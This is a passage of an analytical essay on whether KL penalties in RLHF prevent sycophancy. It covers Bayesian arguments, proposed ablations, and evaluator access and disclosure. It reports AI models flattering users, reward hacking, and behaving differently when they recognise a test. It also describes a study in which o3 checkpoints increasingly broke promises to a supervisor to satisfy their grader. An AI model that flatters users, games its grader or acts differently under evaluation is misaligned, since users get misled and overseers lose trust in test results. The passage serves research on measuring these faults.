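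Only the gold-model experiment matches a KL distance with a measure of quality. For production models, Meta and DeepSeek published KL coefficients, but the detailed investigations of unwanted behavior came from a different company, OpenAI.

### One behavior, several histories

Without the missing entries, very different training histories can explain the same behavior. Suppose a deployed assistant gives the flattering answer to the poem prompt 45% of the time. Any of these histories would produce that result:

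| History | KL from the last reference | Effect of a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model flattered 10% of the time, the reward favored flattery by 1, and β was 0.5 | 0.41 nats | Less flattery |
| The same, but in two rounds with β = 1 and a refreshed reference | 0.12 nats | Less flattery |
| The SFT model already flattered 45% of the time, and the reward was neutral | 0 | None |
| The SFT model flattered 90% of the time, the reward favored honesty by 1.2, and β was 0.5 | 0.63 nats | More flattery |
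| Training left flattery at 10%, and a new system prompt raised it to 45% | 0 | None |

The fourth history has the largest KL distance, even though its penalty kept the model too close to a flattering reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues more generally that a divergence penalty gives near-optimal results only if the reference or the reward is good enough. Staying close to a poor reference limits how good the trained model can become.

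### How much flattery counts against a budget

Call a budget inadequate if it let training make the assistant much more flattering than a tighter budget would have. Bayes' rule tells us how far an observation should change our confidence that a budget was inadequate:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if inadequate) / P(observation if adequate)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deployed assistant has an 80% chance of being sycophantic if its KL budget was inadequate and a 70% chance if its budget was adequate. The second number is high because raters' preferences, SFT data or a system prompt can also cause sycophancy. The likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14. Someone who started at even odds and then saw a sycophantic assistant should be 53% confident that the budget was inadequate, and someone who started at 90% should move to 91%.

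Now suppose a controlled ablation, which changes one part of training and holds the rest fixed, has removed most other causes of sycophancy. Sycophancy is still 80% likely under an inadequate budget but only 10% likely under an adequate one. The likelihood ratio is 8, so observing sycophancy raises the probability of an inadequate budget from 50% to 89%.

If an inadequate KL budget always produced sycophancy, the strength of sycophancy as evidence of an inadequate budget would depend entirely on how often an adequate one produced it too. If an adequate budget did so 70% of the time, observing sycophancy would raise the probability that the budget was inadequate from 50% to only 59%. Collecting more transcripts of a flattering assistant can make us surer that it flatters, but cannot raise that probability above 59%.

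An honest assistant is also weak evidence that the KL budget was adequate. With the first set of numbers, seeing one lowers the probability of an inadequate budget from 50% to 40%. In the ablation, that probability would fall to 18%.

### Selection before release

Defenders of KL budgets who point to the rarity of gibberish have a similar problem, because developers test models and discard the bad ones. Suppose 60% of training runs under an inadequate budget produce noticeable gibberish, compared with 5% under an adequate one. If we could examine a single run chosen in advance and found no gibberish, the probability that its budget was adequate would rise from 50% to about 70%.

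But suppose release tests catch 95% of the runs that produce gibberish. Then about 93% of the models released under the inadequate budget don't produce gibberish, compared with 99.7% under the adequate budget. Seeing a clean released model therefore raises the probability that the budget was adequate from 50% to only 52%.

Developers also repair models before giving more people access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Someone who saw only the later version could not have told how much of its good behavior came from the original training.

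A better reward can have the same visible effect as a tighter budget. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adds a bonus to the reward to allow for errors in the reward model and leaves the KL penalty out of the objective. It uses KL only to track how far the model has drifted, which helps set the size of the correction. The method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

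Choosing among candidate models can remove gibberish and increase flattery at the same time. Suppose one training run in five produces a flattering model, and users prefer any flattering candidate to any honest one. If the developers train ten candidates and release the users' favorite, they release a flattering model 89% of the time. HH may have won among the GPT-4o candidates partly in this way.

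### Reasons to use production evidence anyway

Results from a small, clean experiment may not apply to the production assistants people care about. Even small models can need different settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used KL coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1, a twentyfold range, for four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A developer has little reason to think any of those values would suit a much larger assistant. This is a good argument for running controlled tests on production models, but it doesn't make it any easier to trace a finished assistant's behavior to its KL budget.

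Critics can also point out that similar faults recur across companies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys padding, sycophancy and related faults in models trained on human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks. Critics might argue that sycophancy in ten assistants is better evidence than sycophancy in one.

Ten flattering assistants would be stronger evidence than one if the causes of their flattery were unrelated. Each would multiply the odds that this kind of budget is inadequate by 1.14, so ten would raise the probability from 50% to 79%. But suppose there is a 70% chance that the companies share a cause, such as raters who like flattery, that makes every assistant flatter whatever its budget. Suppose also that without this cause, each assistant flatters a third of the time under an inadequate budget and never under an adequate one.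 A single assistant is then still 80% likely to flatter under an inadequate budget and 70% likely under an adequate one. But if all ten flattered, the shared cause would almost certainly be present, and the odds that the budget is inadequate would stay almost exactly even.

A shared cause is plausible. Lambert writes that biases such as sycophancy reflect problems in people that developers often don't think to cover in their instructions to raters. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues blame the information lost when developers reduce complicated human aims to a simple score. Recurring flattery is therefore good evidence that common rewards are faulty, and it counts against the claim that the usual KL penalties are enough whatever the reward.

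Part of the criticism doesn't apply to open models, because outsiders can measure their KL. If a developer releases the checkpoints from before and after the penalized stage, outsiders can isolate the distance that stage added. The Olmo 3 releases allow such comparisons, while DeepSeek's release of V3-Base and R1 lets them measure only the total distance added by several stages.

Measuring the distance doesn't show what a different budget would have done. Researchers would have to repeat the training to find out, and they need the reward data to do that. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

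### Claims that deployed behavior can settle

A single sycophantic model trained with a known KL penalty would refute the claim that any KL penalty prevents sycophancy. The GPT-4o update does not qualify, because OpenAI has not said whether its training included a penalty. InstructGPT is evidence against a related claim, that a KL penalty keeps a model from learning unwanted habits from its reward. Its developers used β = 0.02 and suspected that the reward model had taught it to hedge too much.

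The same reasoning applies to the claim that a language model becomes useless without a KL penalty. The Tmax models were trained without one and still learned to work through a command line, although their training was often unstable.

Behavior can also set a minimum for the KL distance. If the reference model does something with probability p and the deployed model does it with probability q on the same prompt, then

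KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This holds because sorting all responses into two groups can only hide differences between the models. If an SFT model flatters 10% of the time on the poem prompt and the released assistant does so 86% of the time, the assistant is at least 1.58 nats away on that prompt, and a developer's claim that it stayed within 1 nat would be wrong. We can't infer a maximum from behavior, because the model may have changed in ways that nobody counted. The minimum applies to the total change from the SFT model to the assistant, including merging and any later training.

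Even without these measurements, a flattering assistant shows that the company's safeguards as a whole did not prevent flattery. If we know that training included a KL penalty, we also know that the penalty was not sufficient with that reward and those later stages. That may be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to withdraw a model, but it doesn't much help a researcher choose β.

### A test that changes only the penalty

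A better test would start several training runs from the same SFT checkpoint. Every run would use the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and only β would differ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* did this on a small scale, trying six values of β from 0 to 0.2 for two of its models. It recorded the KL distance every 50 steps and used a gold reward model to judge the responses. A test of a production assistant would need a much larger model, human judges and several random seeds for each value of β, since runs with the same β can end at different KL distances.

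If the researchers save checkpoints of the β = 0 branch at the KL distances the other branches reach, they can compare models trained with and without a penalty at equal distances. A difference in honesty between them would be an effect of the penalty itself, which early stopping could not reproduce.

A second set of branches would keep β the same and change the reference. One would use the SFT model throughout, another would reset the reference at intervals, and a third would use an SFT model trained without flattering examples. The interval also needs recording, because Ackermann and colleagues found that more training steps between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL distance.

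Researchers should test changes to the reward separately from changes to the KL coefficient β. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which used GRPO to train models against sycophancy, shows how much reward changes can matter. In the simplest version, the KL distance rose steadily while the answers collapsed to a few words. Adding a minimum answer length made training more stable. In the final version, the reward kept growing while the KL distance stayed close to zero. If a developer added a minimum length and changed β at the same time, nobody could tell which had helped.

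Calculating a KL distance exactly requires considering every possible response, which is rarely feasible. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) uses a Rao-Blackwellized estimate, which averages over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled token. This reduces noise and adds almost no computation.

The prompts should resemble real use and include the assistant's normal system prompt, partly because models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this as one of three main limits on testing only a final checkpoint. The researchers should also report KL separately for requests such as feedback on a user's writing, where an average over all prompts could hide a large change.

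### What the human judges should be asked

New judgments have to come from people whose ratings did not train the reward model. Even then, asking them which answer they like could reproduce the preference for flattery that the test is meant to detect. Factual questions like those in Shapira and colleagues' study avoid this problem, because judges who have the correct answer can check whether the assistant endorsed the user's mistake.

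Feedback on poems has no answer key, but the researchers could have several readers rate each poem without knowing who wrote it. Judges could then check whether the assistant's praise exceeds those ratings, and whether it increases when the user claims to be the author.

Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, a coauthor of the gold-model study, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The test could have both prompt writers and strangers rate them. If the writers rated flattering answers higher than the strangers did, that would support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favor agreement with their own beliefs.

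Detecting small effects would require many judgments. The researchers would need about 3,800 independent answers from each branch to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 10% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 10% to 45%, a little over 20 from each branch would be enough.

The results could distinguish between explanations that look the same in a finished assistant. If flattery rises from the first steps in every branch, that would suggest the reward is the cause. If honesty improves and then declines, that would suggest overoptimization, and the KL divergence at the peak would suggest a budget for that reward. If the SFT checkpoint is already as flattering as the final models, the cause came before RLHF.

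The developers could then apply the same merging, further training and system prompt to each branch to find out what users would experience. If the differences between branches disappeared, β would matter little for that product, even if it had a large effect during reinforcement learning.

### Checkpoints from one o3 run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more researchers can learn with access to training checkpoints. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They asked whether the model was trying to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, or to do what users and developers wanted. Researchers can't tell these aims apart by observing ordinary behavior when the grader rewards what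 the developers intend.

The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
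|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints came from the same run, so differences between companies or pretrained models cannot explain the change. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. In a broader set of 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader tended to grow during the o3 run, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

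This comparison does not isolate the effect of a KL penalty, because many things change between an early and a late checkpoint, including the distance from the starting model. Testing the penalty would require two runs that branch from the same checkpoint with different values of β. The results also don't describe the o3 that customers used, since these checkpoints had no safety training.

### Who could run the test

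The developers have everything they need to run it. Outside evaluators have recently gained some of the necessary access, though for other purposes.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as too commercially sensitive to publish and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautions in the article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

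Evaluators with private information can disagree with a company in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted.

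OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will study, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo gets selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and computing power for its own tests. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

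If either team also had access to token probabilities, it could measure the KL distance between checkpoints. But this is not a stated aim of any of the four pilots, and a full test would also require new training runs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot's more limited access with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered earlier.

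Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most branches in a KL experiment would be such models, so an evaluator working under the same terms could compare them but not publish the comparison.

### What developers have to disclose

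Current transparency rules are unlikely to fill the gap. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The document sets out procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which a company can describe without giving the KL coefficient of its chat assistant. Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act comes closer because it calls for documentation of training methods and key design choices, but developers provide this to regulators on request and do not have to publish it.

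Transparency indexes can reward companies for disclosing information but cannot force them to do so. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, awards a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out.

Developers sometimes publish sensitive measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Developers calculate both perplexity and KL from token probabilities, so OpenAI could also publish an assistant's KL distance from a named SFT model, broken down by prompt type, without releasing either model's weights or training data.
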